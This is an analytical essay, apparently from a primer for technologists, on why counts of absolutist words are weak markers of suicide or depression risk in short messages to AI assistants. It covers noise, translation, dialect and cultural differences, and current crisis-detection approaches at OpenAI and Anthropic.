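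*AI and Suicide Prevention (2026)*, a primer for people who build technology, describes clinical risk assessment as a judgement that combines what a person says with their circumstances and history, rather than relying on any single sign. Past behaviour, especially earlier self-harm or attempts, is the strongest predictor, but nobody can predict with certainty who will make an attempt. An assistant usually has none of this history at the start of a conversation, and people at high risk may deny suicidal thoughts when asked. An indirect marker in the user's wording would therefore be valuable if it worked.

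Testing whether absolutist language marks suicide risk would require collecting the same people's messages over many months and recording the dates of any suicide attempts. Researchers could then compare each person's messages from the days before an attempt with their messages from other days. At the American rate for 2018, only about 56 of 10,000 randomly chosen adults would attempt suicide in a year, and many of those might write little beforehand. Recruiting people who had recently attempted suicide would provide more cases, but a marker that worked for them would still need testing on people with no such history.

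## What a short message can show

Every post in the forum study had at least 100 words, but a typical message to an assistant is far shorter. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) found a median user prompt of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) in real conversations with language models. Users of a customer service agent wrote a median of 19 words, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026).

Most texts of this length contain no absolutist words, whoever wrote them. If each word has a probability *p* of being on the list, independently of the others, then:

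chance of at least one absolutist word in *n* words = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.97% of words are absolutist, the average on the control forums, a 20-word message has an 18% chance of containing at least one. At 1.80%, the average on the suicidal ideation forums, the chance is 30%. Finding an absolutist word therefore multiplies the odds that the writer belongs to the suicidal ideation group by 30/18, or about 1.7. If one user in 100 is at risk overall, about 1.7 in 100 of those whose message contains such a word would be at risk. Finding none multiplies the odds by about 0.85, which offers little reassurance.

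| Words | At least one, at 0.97% | At least one, at 1.80% | Odds multiplied by, if at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 62% | 84% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

A 1,000-word text is expected to contain about 10 absolutist words at the lower rate and 18 at the higher, so only their number is informative, not their presence. A 20-word message usually contains none or one, which gives it an index of 0% or 5%. One listed word puts any message of fewer than 50 words above a gate set at 2%. Two listed words in 20 would multiply the odds that the writer uses them at the higher rate by about 3, but even at that rate only 5% of messages have that many.

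Suppose a program compares pairs of 20-word messages, with one message in each pair written at each rate. In 61% of pairs, both messages contain the same number of absolutist words, usually zero. The message written at the higher rate contains more in 26% of pairs and fewer in 13%.

Developers who test a gate on simulated users could easily miss this problem. In *Screen Before You Serve*, simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words, nearly six times as many as real ones. If absolutist words appeared at the same rate as in the control forums, about two-thirds of 111-word texts would contain one, compared with 17% of 19-word texts.

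### Counting noise in the forum data

An index calculated from a short text can be far from the writer's usual rate by chance alone. The standard deviation of this error is:

noise = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a 20-word message and an absolutist word rate of 0.97%, the noise is 2.2 percentage points. A gate would need to detect the difference between the control and suicidal ideation forums, which is only 0.83 points.

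The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much forum members really differed from one another. If each of the 19 control forums supplied the intended 30,000 words, the 2,373 members wrote about 240 words each. The noise would then be 0.63 points, or a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 0.40. The observed variance among members was 0.72 (0.85²), so counting noise would make up a little over half of it. On the suicidal ideation forums, where members wrote about 326 words each, noise would make up half of the variance (0.54 out of 1.08).

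Subtracting the noise leaves an estimate of how well the index could separate the two groups if every member had written an unlimited amount:

*d* = 0.83 / √((0.32 + 0.54) / 2) ≈ 1.3

That is well above the observed person-level effect of 0.87 and corresponds to an AUC of about 0.81. Even with unlimited text, then, the index would put roughly one pair in five in the wrong order. Adding back the noise for a given word count shows how well the index could do on shorter texts.

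| Words per person | Noise at 0.97% | *d* | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 points | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.26 | 0.81 |

The AUC for 20-word messages is slightly too high because most of them score exactly zero. Counting ties as half in the pairs described above gives 0.57.

These estimates also assume that everyone in a group wrote the same amount. If half the control members had written 120 words and half 360, the average would still be 240, but the noise variance would be a third larger because short texts vary more. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone gave longer texts more weight in their statistical model, which limits the effect of this noise on their group comparisons.

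The formula also assumes that words occur independently, but absolutist words tend to cluster. People repeat them for emphasis ("never, ever again"), and some subjects attract several at once, as in "all applicants must complete every section". This makes counts vary more than the formula predicts.

Both problems mean that more of the observed variance may have been noise. If so, the limit for unlimited text would be higher than 1.3, and it would take more text to get near it. But the calculation also assumes that the extra text would be more opening posts on suicide forums, whereas an assistant's users write about whatever they need help with.

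### How much text is enough

On the same figures, an ordinary writer would need about 1,200 words, or 60 messages of 20 words, before counting noise made up only a fifth of the variance between people. In a single 20-word message, noise makes up about 94% of the variance.

LIWC's *How It Works* also recommends scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words, and describes results from 10,000 words as far more reliable than results from 100. According to LIWC's help page, the program leaves some summary scores, such as "analytical thinking", blank when a text is too short to support them. But all-or-none is an ordinary category that is scored even for very short texts, so a one-word answer of "Never" scores 100%.

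*Text length and short texts* (Liimatta, 2024) reports that corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, often discard texts shorter than 400, 500 or 1,000 words. Such a cutoff would exclude most social media posts and nearly everything people type to an assistant. Liimatta suggests comparing each text only with others of exactly the same length. This would stop a gate from treating 5% absolutist words in a short message as equivalent to 5% in an essay, but it can't add the information that a short message lacks. Among 20-word messages written at the control rate, 82% contain no absolutist words, so a message with just one ranks above 82% of them, and a message with two ranks above 98%.

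Research on personality suggests that more text may be necessary than the noise formula implies. *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub* (2021) reports that programs inferring personality from word use gave unreliable results below 100 words and mostly did best with 600 to 1,200. Haber (2015), in *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, used a stricter test, comparing samples of a person's writing with everything that person had written. Samples needed 4,000 to 5,000 words for the average personality score to come within 10 percentiles of the score from the full text. These scores combine many categories of words, so a single category of rare words probably needs at least as much text.

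### Adding up conversations

Pooling a user's messages reduces the noise, but a single conversation usually has too few messages to help much. *ShareChat* (2025) describes a dataset of 142,808 conversations from five platforms, with a median of two turns. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) breaks the analysed conversations down by product and reports a median of three exchanges for ChatGPT and one for Perplexity, an AI search service. Three 20-word messages total 60 words, and at that length the noise is still about 1.3 points. The mean for ChatGPT was 7.5 exchanges, so some conversations are much longer than the median, and a count would be less noisy in those.

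Messages from one conversation also resemble one another. Haber found that a run of consecutive tweets gave a less accurate picture of a person than the same number of tweets picked at random. Sixty messages from one evening are therefore a poorer measure of how someone usually writes than 60 spread over a year. A crisis gate might need to detect an unusual evening, but an evening spent drafting a tenancy agreement would also look unusual.

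An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can collect a larger and more varied sample. Liimatta warns that combining texts blurs the differences between them. A formal text combined with a casual one looks moderately formal. Similarly, a despairing message added to months of spreadsheet questions produces a fairly ordinary index.

Suppose an assistant has stored 1,200 words from a user who uses absolutist words at the control forums' rate of 0.97%. One night the user becomes suicidal and writes another 100 words at a rate of 1.80%. The expected index for the whole history rises by only 0.06 points, to 1.03%, while the noise in a history that long is 0.27 points. If the assistant considers only the latest 100 words, the noise is at least 1 point, which is more than the difference between the groups.

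No length works well for this window, because if it is long enough to give a stable count, most of the words in it were written before the user's mood changed. A long history is better suited to measuring a lasting habit of speech. Even a perfectly measured rise would be hard to interpret, because Bauer and colleagues found that absolutist words went with slightly better mood within the same person's gloomy recordings.

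### Absolutist words in messages to ChatGPT

The most direct evidence on assistants comes from *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026). The 766 participants, from the US, UK and Canada, donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The 195 who scored 10 or more, the threshold for moderate depression, used 4.33 absolutist words per 1,000, compared with 3.68 for the others. The effect size was 0.22, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56.

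The average participant supplied 244 conversations, so a lack of text is unlikely to explain such a weak result. Correcting the depression forums for noise in the same way as the suicidal ideation forums raises their effect against the controls from 0.52 to about 0.7. Sehgal and colleagues found less than a third of that, despite having far longer records than the forum researchers. Their comparison group included people with mild symptoms, which would have narrowed the gap. The topics of the conversations probably mattered more, because even in the group with higher scores, only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health.

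The groups differed more in what they used ChatGPT for. Participants with higher scores sought support in 11.3% of the conversations examined for this, compared with 5.3% for the others (effect size 0.46). They also had more conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (effect size 0.36). A language model labelled the support-seeking conversations, and the researchers had not validated its labels, but the time-of-day finding did not depend on them.

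Sehgal and colleagues also trained a model to identify the higher-scoring participants from their language alone. The best version used all the LIWC categories and had an AUC of 0.59. Of the people it flagged, 34% scored 10 or more, compared with 25% of all participants. The researchers judged this insufficient for screening or triage.

They do see a use for the history itself. A person who returns to the same trouble month after month may look ordinary in any one message. They suggest that an assistant might summarize recurring themes, or point to sources of help when someone discloses much more than they usually do. An assistant could do either by tracking what a user talks about, without counting "always" and "never".

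### The same words in different kinds of text

The ChatGPT users also had a strikingly low index overall. The table compares their rates with those from the earlier studies.

| Text | Fewer or no symptoms | More symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to ChatGPT (Sehgal and colleagues) | 0.37% | 0.43% |
| Young people's answers about imagined situations (Al-Mosaiwi) | 0.83% | 0.82% |
| Posts on control and depression forums (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone) | 0.97% | 1.45% |
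| Spoken answers about mood, in German (Bauer and colleagues) | 1.60% | 2.12% |

The kind of text affects the share of absolutist words more than the writer's symptoms do. German speakers who had never been depressed used a higher share than people on English-language depression forums, and ChatGPT users with symptoms used less than half the share found in the control forums. Some of these differences come from the language and from how the researchers counted, and messages to ChatGPT can include code or pasted documents. A threshold of 1.5% taken from the forums would still be far too high for a long ChatGPT history, but a 20-word message would exceed it with one absolutist word.

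Haber found large differences even among one company's internal blogs, forums and wikis, where average rates differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations in 10 of 68 LIWC categories. When Haber added tweets and business emails to the comparison, the number rose to 54. Haber concluded that researchers should not carry scores from one medium to another without first adjusting them to what is normal in the new medium.

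Chats with human helpers, such as the Dutch helpline's, would not give an assistant a ready-made norm either. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), people write shorter, blunter and less grammatical messages to AI assistants than to human agents, although they express about as much emotion. Short messages also leave many LIWC categories with little to measure. *Mind the Style* (2026) applied LIWC to conversations between participants and a chatbot but reported only 37 categories, because scores in the others varied too little to analyse.

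In some settings, all-or-nothing language may even predict the absence of depression. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) describes a model trained on recorded conversations in primary care, in which a higher all-or-none score counted as evidence against depression. The transcripts included the clinicians' words, and the model weighed many other categories at the same time, so depressed patients may not have used fewer of these words themselves. But a developer who applied the forum result to those conversations would raise a patient's depression score for the same words that led this model to lower it.

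## Other languages and cultures

AI assistants answer people in dozens of languages, but nearly all the evidence on absolutist words comes from English, with some from German. In a chapter of the thesis, Al-Mosaiwi repeated the forum study in French, German, Russian and Spanish, which is the widest test of whether its result holds in other languages.

### The forum study in four more languages

Al-Mosaiwi looked for six control forums, six depression forums and six suicidal ideation forums in each language. The control forums covered topics such as parenting, gardening, work and retirement. Al-Mosaiwi found only five suitable depression forums in French and matched them with five controls. Suicidal ideation forums were much scarcer, with one each in French, German and Russian and none in Spanish. That made 49 forums, and the degrees of freedom in the analysis imply about 3,500 writers.

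Al-Mosaiwi had to check the sites through Google Translate, and the addresses in the appendix raise doubts about a few of them. Three of the six German control forums belong to the same Swiss magazine. The address listed for one Spanish depression forum is for a thread on a social phobia site about why people from Antioquia, Colombia, are so conceited.

In all four languages, absolutist words were more common on the depression forums than on the control forums. The thesis gives only forum-level effects. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the thesis's means and the standard deviations among individual writers, as for the English forums.

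| Language | Control | Depression | Forum-level *d* | Person-level *d* | AUC for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.97% | 1.45% | 3.14 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| French | 1.13% | 1.54% | 2.26 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| German | 1.34% | 2.03% | 2.96 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Spanish | 0.93% | 1.55% | 2.90 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Russian | 0.84% | 1.54% | 4.77 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The person-level effects in other languages are at least as large as the English one, so the original finding was not specific to English. There are now two independent German results of similar size, including an effect of about 0.58 from Bauer and colleagues' recordings of diagnosed speakers.

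The results from the new forums don't support using the index to distinguish suicidal people from other depressed people. The averages for suicidal ideation were 1.54% in French, 1.56% in Russian and 2.08% in German, all within 0.05 percentage points of the depression averages. With only one suicidal ideation forum per language, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and Al-Mosaiwi suggests that more data might reveal one. But the difference in English was small for individuals, and nobody has yet replicated it in another language.

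Negative emotion words separated the depression forums from the controls better than absolutist words did in every one of the four languages. Al-Mosaiwi sets this aside on the grounds that negative emotion words concern what people think, while absolutist words and pronouns concern how they think. A psychologist may care about that distinction, but a developer who wants to find distressed users has no reason to. (The thesis's abstract also describes absolutist words as better markers than negative emotion words, which contradicts the results of this chapter.)

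After Al-Mosaiwi controlled for negative emotion words and pronouns, the groups still differed in their use of absolutist words in all four languages. By the same calculation as for English, group membership accounted for about 7% of the remaining variation in German, 4% in Spanish, 2% in Russian and less than 1% in French.

The five languages are all European and all Indo-European, which is too narrow a sample to support Al-Mosaiwi's conclusion that the phenomenon is not specific to any language or culture. Forum users in these countries may also have more in common with one another than with the people around them who never post.

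Ordinary writers also differ between languages, so a single threshold would flag different shares of them. The German control forums had an index of 1.34%, not far below the English depression forums' average of 1.45%. If a developer used 1.45% as the threshold for long posts in every language, and scores followed a bell curve, it would flag about 29% of the English control writers, 45% of the German ones and 15% of the Russian ones. To flag 29% in each language, the threshold would have to be about 1.8% in German and 1.2% in Russian.

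### What translation does to a word list

Some of these differences come from the word lists. The 19 English words had passed a frequency check and a review by five judges. Al-Mosaiwi translated them into the other languages with Google Translate, then refined the results with native speakers. The printed lists range from 14 entries in Russian to 37 in German, including two repeats, and they lack some words a reader would expect.

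The Russian list lacks "nikogda" ("never"). The Spanish list has the feminine "todas" but not the masculine "todos", the usual word for "everyone", so "Todos me odian" ("Everyone hates me") scores zero. The Spanish list also contains "completar" ("to complete", as in completing a form).

Translating "must" causes problems in almost every language. The French list includes "doit", the form used with "he", "she" or "it", but not "dois", the form used with "I". "Je dois réussir" ("I must succeed") therefore scores zero, although it is the kind of self-imposed demand that Ellis blamed for depression. "Il doit pleuvoir" ("It must be raining") scores 33%. The Russian list includes "dolzhen", which a man uses for himself, but not "dolzhna", which a woman uses. In German, "muss" is the everyday word for "have to", so "Ich muss noch einkaufen" ("I still have to go shopping") counts as absolutist.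 English speakers mostly say "have to" in such sentences, which isn't on the English list.

These problems arise because most European languages change the endings of words much more than English does. "Every" has one form, but its German equivalent has five: "jeder", "jede", "jedes", "jeden" and "jedem". Al-Mosaiwi's list includes all of them except "jedes", so it misses "jedes Mal" ("every time"), a phrase people often use to overgeneralise. Bauer and colleagues avoided this by including every relevant form of each German word.

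Even so, the Russian list, which had the fewest entries and lacked "never", produced the largest effect. Missing words have little effect on a comparison of averages, but a form missing from the list can lower the index for a single user's message from 20% to zero.

Negation is harder to fix than missing forms. English normally needs only one negative word, with "anything" after it. Someone looking for a light switch might say "I can't see anything" in English or "No veo nada" (literally "Not I-see nothing") in Spanish. The English sentence scores zero because "anything" is not on the English list. The Spanish sentence scores 33% because "nada" is on the Spanish list, and it would score 67% if that list also included "no", as the all-or-none category in LIWC-22 does.

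The table takes "Nobody ever tells me anything" through five languages, using the lists in the thesis.

| Language | Sentence | Listed words | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Nobody ever tells me anything | ever | 20% |
| German | Niemand sagt mir jemals etwas | jemals | 20% |
| French | Personne ne me dit jamais rien | jamais, rien | 33% |
| Spanish | Nadie me dice nunca nada | nunca, nada | 40% |
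| Russian | Mne nikto nikogda nichego ne govorit | nichego | 17% |

The sentence means the same in every row. Adding the missing "nikogda" to the Russian list would double the Russian score to 33%. The Spanish score is higher than the French one only because French needs the extra word "ne", which lengthens the sentence without adding to the count.

A developer cannot reuse the English corrections either. In English, "not nothing" means "something", so Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone subtract it. In Spanish, French and Russian, a second negative reinforces the first, so subtracting such phrases would remove sincere absolute statements. The chapter describes no correction for misleading phrases in any of the four languages.

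Extra negatives matter more if depressed people negate more often than others, which they may. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* covers 6,962 users of a German crisis chat, whose average age was about 17. Each additional percentage point of negations in a user's messages was associated with 11% higher odds that the counsellor had noted psychiatric symptoms. The negation category includes "never", but also "no" and "not". In a language that doubles its negatives, some of the apparent effect of absolutist words could therefore come from plain negation.

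### Phrases, word order and scripts without spaces

Phrases are harder to translate than single words. For their study of the Dutch suicide helpline, ten Thij and colleagues took more care with the translation than Al-Mosaiwi had. Four bilingual Dutch speakers each translated the English list, the team merged the four versions, and two experts in cognitive behavioural therapy checked that the translated phrases still expressed distorted thinking.

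Dutch word order was the main obstacle. English keeps "will fail" together, but Dutch often moves the second verb to the end of the sentence, with any number of words between. The team therefore wrote many of the Dutch entries as patterns with gaps. Of the 265 entries, 171 are patterns, though some of these only allow for different endings or spellings. One pattern for labelling is "ik" ("I") followed at any distance by "nooit" ("never"). It is meant to catch harsh self-descriptions but also matches "Ik woon in Utrecht en het regent hier nooit" ("I live in Utrecht and it never rains here").

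Another pattern matches messages that contain the Dutch word "of" twice, because "of" means "or" and repeating it can express a choice between two extremes. This could catch dichotomies that lists of single words miss. But "of" also means "whether", so "Ik weet niet of ik thee of koffie wil" ("I don't know whether I want tea or coffee") would count as all-or-nothing thinking.

Languages also differ in what counts as a word, which changes the total word count a program uses to calculate the share of absolutist words. Finnish can express "in my house too" as the single word "talossanikin". A Finnish message therefore contains fewer words than its English translation, and one absolutist word makes up a larger share of it.

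Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so software has to decide where each word ends. The Chinese for "I don't want to do anything" is 我什么都不想做, literally "I what all not want do". A program could divide it into six words, or into five if it treats "not want" as one. If "all" (都) is on the list, the index is 17% with six words and 20% with five. The Chinese sentence requires 都, even though its English translation contains no listed word.

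### The trouble with "ganz"

A correct translation can still mislead. The German word for "whole", "ganz", was the most frequent listed word in Bauer and colleagues' recordings. "Ganz allein" means "completely alone", but "ganz gut" usually means "quite good" or "not bad", with "ganz" weakening the adjective.

Bauer and colleagues first asked people how they were feeling. A common German answer to that question is "Mir geht es ganz gut" ("I'm doing all right"), which has an absolutist index of 20% because one of its five words, "ganz", counts as absolutist. The warmer "Mir geht es gut" has an index of zero.

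Two native speakers translated the word list into German, and a third person translated it back to check it. The two English versions agreed 95% of the time. Back-translation catches mistakes such as "completar", but it can't catch the problem with "ganz", because a translator who sees "ganz" on its own in a list will correctly write "whole". Finding that problem requires looking at how people use the word in sentences.

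Bauer and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest that the index may reflect vague, overgeneral language more than exaggeration. That would substantially change what it measures, because Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone chose words that leave no room for nuance, while "ganz gut" ("quite good") is a qualified judgment.

The softer meaning of "ganz" might also explain the odd result that, within one person's gloomy recordings, more absolutist words went with a slightly less depressed mood. Someone slightly low might say "Mir geht es nicht ganz so gut" ("I'm not doing so well"), which scores 14% because the researchers did not correct for negation. Someone who feels much worse might say "Schlecht" ("Bad"), which scores zero. Bauer and colleagues found that "ganz" was among the words behind the reversal, which fits this explanation, though they did not separate its two meanings.

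The forms of "ganz" with endings usually mean "whole", as in "die ganze Zeit" ("the whole time"). A program that counted only these forms would miss "ganz allein" ("completely alone") and still count "eine ganze Menge" ("quite a lot"). Neither German study reports how much of the difference between groups would remain if the form without an ending were left out.

Absolutist words in other languages can also have meanings that aren't absolute. In German, "immer" means "always", but "immer noch" means "still". The French list includes "plein" for "full", but "J'ai plein d'amis" means "I have lots of friends". The Russian "nichego" means "nothing", but as a common reply to "How are you?" it means "All right", so a user who writes only that could have an index of 100%.

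### Languages with other markers but no test of this one

Researchers have looked for signs of depression in other languages too, but they have mostly studied words other than absolutist ones. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students to recall good and bad memories. Those with depressive symptoms used more negative words about both and said "I" more often when recalling bad ones.

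*Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* reports that "I" was not an important marker of depression on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers suggest this is because depressed people on Weibo often leave out the subject of a sentence, and because writers can use the Chinese "I" to express closeness to someone else. So even a well-known English marker depends on the language's grammar and the writer's task.

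*Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder* compares Romanian patients with controls using the Romanian version of LIWC 2015, which lacks the all-or-none category added to the program later. The search-engine research covered Japan, but it used national totals rather than individual people's writing.

A developer therefore can't assume that a marker tested on European forums will work in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Hindi or Portuguese. The safest course would be to repeat what Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone did in English: start with candidate words from the language, check how people use them, and compare their use among people whose mental health has been assessed.

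### A dispute over books in three languages

*Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (2021) makes the largest claim about distorted language across countries. It traces distorted phrases through Google's scanned books in English, Spanish and German. Johan Bollen, who led the study, had also worked on the phrase lists for English tweets and Dutch chats. The paper reports that the phrases declined or held steady for most of the 20th century, then rose over the last two decades to well above earlier levels, including those of both world wars. The team suggested that economic change, new technology and social media might be involved.

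To account for changes in the collection, the team compared the distorted phrases with randomly chosen ones. The random phrases showed no such rise, according to Broadstreet's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams*. But the article also quotes the historian Benjamin Schmidt as saying that "everything they find is explained by Google ingesting different books".

In *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) argued that the collection had shifted towards fiction since 2000. They found that words more typical of fiction had risen more in frequency. Characters in novels think aloud and quarrel, so a collection with more novels would contain more phrases such as "everyone thinks" even if no author's outlook had changed.

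In *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues accepted part of this. The phrases were about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they estimated that the growth of fiction between 1980 and 2019 would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16%, much less than the observed rise. Removing Google's fiction collection from the English total hardly changed the curve.

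That answers the objection about fiction well, but not Schmidt's broader one. Memoirs, self-help books and chatty journalism could also have become more common, and excluding fiction doesn't remove them. Comparing with random phrases doesn't solve this, because a shift towards conversational writing would raise "everyone thinks" far more than a phrase picked at random. Younes and Reips (2019), in *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*, had recommended checking results in several languages, as Bollen's team did, and also across different collections in the same language.

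Bollen and colleagues themselves reported that fiction contains 43% more of these phrases than books in general. On Twitter, people who had announced a diagnosis of depression used phrases from the same list in 23.2% of their tweets, compared with 17.3% for random users, a relative difference of 34%. The two percentages were counted differently, but they suggest that a change of genre can alter a crisis marker's score at least as much as depression does.

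### Answering styles and American bloggers

People who share a language may still use it differently, and psychologists have long reported such differences on questionnaires. Al-Mosaiwi reports that several studies found Black and Latin American respondents chose the ends of a scale more often than white Americans did, while Asian American and Japanese respondents chose them less often. Other studies linked end-of-scale answers to less education. The results are not very consistent, and a difference that appears on a five-point scale can disappear on a ten-point one.

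If absolutist words reflect the same habit as choosing end-of-scale answers, the index might run higher in some groups for reasons unrelated to mental health. Al-Mosaiwi tested the link between such answers and word choice using star-rated online reviews of films, tourist attractions and products. The 19 absolutist words correlated strongly with ratings at either end of the scale. A program using only 18 common function words could tell reviews with end-of-scale ratings from the rest with over 90% accuracy.

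The words that marked these reviews were no more common in one-star reviews than in five-star reviews, so they identify furious and delighted customers equally. The study also compared reviews, not reviewers. Someone who loved a hotel will give it five stars and call it "absolutely perfect", which reveals little about how that person answers questionnaires or thinks about life.

Al-Mosaiwi then collected 200 blogs, 50 each by white, Black, Asian American and Latin American writers, on subjects such as food, fashion, politics and parenting. The groups did not differ significantly in their use of the 19 absolutist words. The only significant difference was in their use of a separate list of moderate words, which made up 1.36% of the Latin American bloggers' text and 1.78% of the white bloggers'.

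This is mildly reassuring, but the test was not sensitive. With 50 blogs per group, it was likely to detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. The person-level effect for depression on the English forums was 0.52, so the test could have missed a gap between ethnic groups as large as the one between depressed and control writers. Al-Mosaiwi notes that the averages leaned in the direction the questionnaire studies had predicted.

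The study had other weaknesses. Al-Mosaiwi mostly judged the bloggers' ethnicity from their photographs and found many of them through published lists of recommended blogs. People who write for an audience about food or travel may use more standard English than they would in a private message at night. Most importantly, the study did not measure depression. Two groups can have the same average index even if the index rises with depression in only one of them.

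### Markers that failed for Black Americans

Other markers have shown that kind of difference. Rai and colleagues (2024) compared the Facebook posts of Black and white Americans and found that using "I" was associated with depression only among the white users. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* also cites this result as a warning against generalising. Rai and colleagues also trained models to predict depression from words, short phrases, topics and LIWC categories. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, reproduces the correlations between these models' predictions and users' depression.

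| Model trained on | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' language | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' language | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained on white users accounted for about 15% of the variation in depression among other white users, but less than 2% among Black users. Training on Black users' language made no difference, so a lack of Black users in the training data was not the only problem. A neural network that represents words in context produced even lower correlations for Black users, at 0.10 and 0.06.

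Rai and colleagues' main explanation was that depression may not show in the language of Black people. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, thinks the lack of markers has more to do with Facebook than with Black people. Posts there are public, many adults still consider disclosing a mental illness taboo, and people who face racism have extra reasons to be guarded. De Freitas expects them to talk about depression in more private settings.

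A conversation with an AI assistant is more private than a Facebook post, so if De Freitas is right, the markers might work better in those conversations. That should be tested before anyone relies on it. The figures are also for whole models, so the effect of absolutist words alone is unknown. They still show that developers should test any language marker separately for each group, because a marker can do well on average across all users and still barely work for some groups.

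### Thinking styles outside Western samples

A marker can also fail in a population where the thinking style it is meant to detect has little to do with depression. *What Diverse Samples Can Teach Us About Cognitive Vulnerability to Depression* (Haeffel, Burke and colleagues, 2023) examined a tendency to draw sweeping conclusions from bad events. In the questionnaire, people imagine six setbacks and rate how lasting the causes would be, how much else in life they would affect, what would follow and what the setback would mean about their own worth. Someone who thinks one failure will last for ever and spoil everything scores high, and absolutist words are supposed to reveal a similar way of thinking.

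Scores on this questionnaire correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.53 to 0.59 among Western adults, Black American adults and American students. Among 50 young adults from an orphanage in Honduras, the correlation was 0.30, and it fell to 0.12 without one unusual participant. Among 34 Nepali adults, mostly women, receiving help from a mental health charity, the correlation was −0.11.

The Nepali participants had answered a shorter version about a single event, which was not very reliable. But that version still correlated with symptoms in the other groups where the researchers tried it, even though its reliability was similarly low there. The small samples are a bigger concern. Haeffel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which related thinking styles did predict depression in Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and parts of Asia.

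The Honduran orphanage group had less of the negative thinking style than the American students but more symptoms of depression (average scores of 14.0 and 8.4 on the same scale). Haeffel and colleagues suggest that severe hardship can make anyone depressed, whatever their habits of thought, so the thinking style makes a difference mainly when life is easier. If so, a gate based on absolutist words would work worst for people in crisis because of poverty, war or violence, who may describe a desperate situation in measured and accurate language.

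### Age, dialect and belief

The person-level effects that Bathina and colleagues found on Twitter correspond to an AUC of about 0.69 for users aged 18 or under and 0.58 for those aged 40 or over. These figures are for the whole phrase list, so they may not apply to absolutist words. The list worked best in the youngest group, which counts against the idea that teenage exaggeration makes such phrases useless. Teenagers may use more of these phrases than older people in ordinary conversation, and more still when depressed. If so, each age group would need its own threshold.

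Dialect raises the same problem as Spanish and Russian grammar. Many varieties of English, including African American English and several working-class British dialects, use a second negative for agreement or emphasis. In these dialects, "I never said nothing" means the same as "I never said anything", but its index is 50% instead of 25%. A program that uses the 19-word list would score speakers of these dialects higher for their grammar alone, and the comparison of American blogs would not have shown this if the bloggers wrote in standard English.

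Religious language is full of absolute statements that comfort the people who make them. "God is always with me" and "Everything happens for a reason" each contain a word counted as absolutist. Someone who writes them may be coping well, or may be repeating them because they are close to despair, and a word count can't distinguish between the two.

Some autistic people may also write differently for reasons unrelated to mood, for instance by stating a rule or preference without the softening words that others add. Ten Thij and colleagues note that neurodevelopmental conditions are associated with differences in thinking style, and that some groups of neurodivergent people have higher rates of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Triage could therefore raise a false alarm about a neurodivergent person or miss a crisis. The helpline did not record such diagnoses, so the researchers could not check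 whether distorted phrases meant the same thing in these users' messages.

People writing in a second language have fewer words to choose from. A learner who doesn't know "hardly ever" may write "never", and a Spanish speaker may carry a double negative into English and write "I don't have nothing to eat". Learners may also avoid less familiar words such as "utterly" or "constantly". An upset user may switch to their first language mid-conversation, and a program that counts only English words would then miss any absolutist words they use.

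## How AI assistants detect a crisis now, and what the marker adds

A fixed word list can fail when someone changes language, dialect or spelling. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, instead describe using language models to assess the conversation as a whole. Neither company mentions absolutist wording in its main public accounts of how it detects a crisis. Such wording may still affect the result, because a model trained on examples can learn to use cues that nobody chose.

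### What OpenAI and Anthropic have built

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and the replies it does and does not want. The company uses these guides to train ChatGPT and to check the model's behaviour before and after release. For suicide and self-harm, it looks for both direct statements and weaker signs that add up.

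Detection can change which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, even if the user had picked a different model. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), by October 2025 many of these conversations were going to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that users would get a helpful answer sooner.

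In 2026 OpenAI extended detection beyond the current conversation. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time and only when a serious concern arises. Averaging an index over months of messages can hide one despairing evening among many ordinary requests. Safety summaries avoid this problem because later messages don't dilute a note that the user talked about suicide last week.

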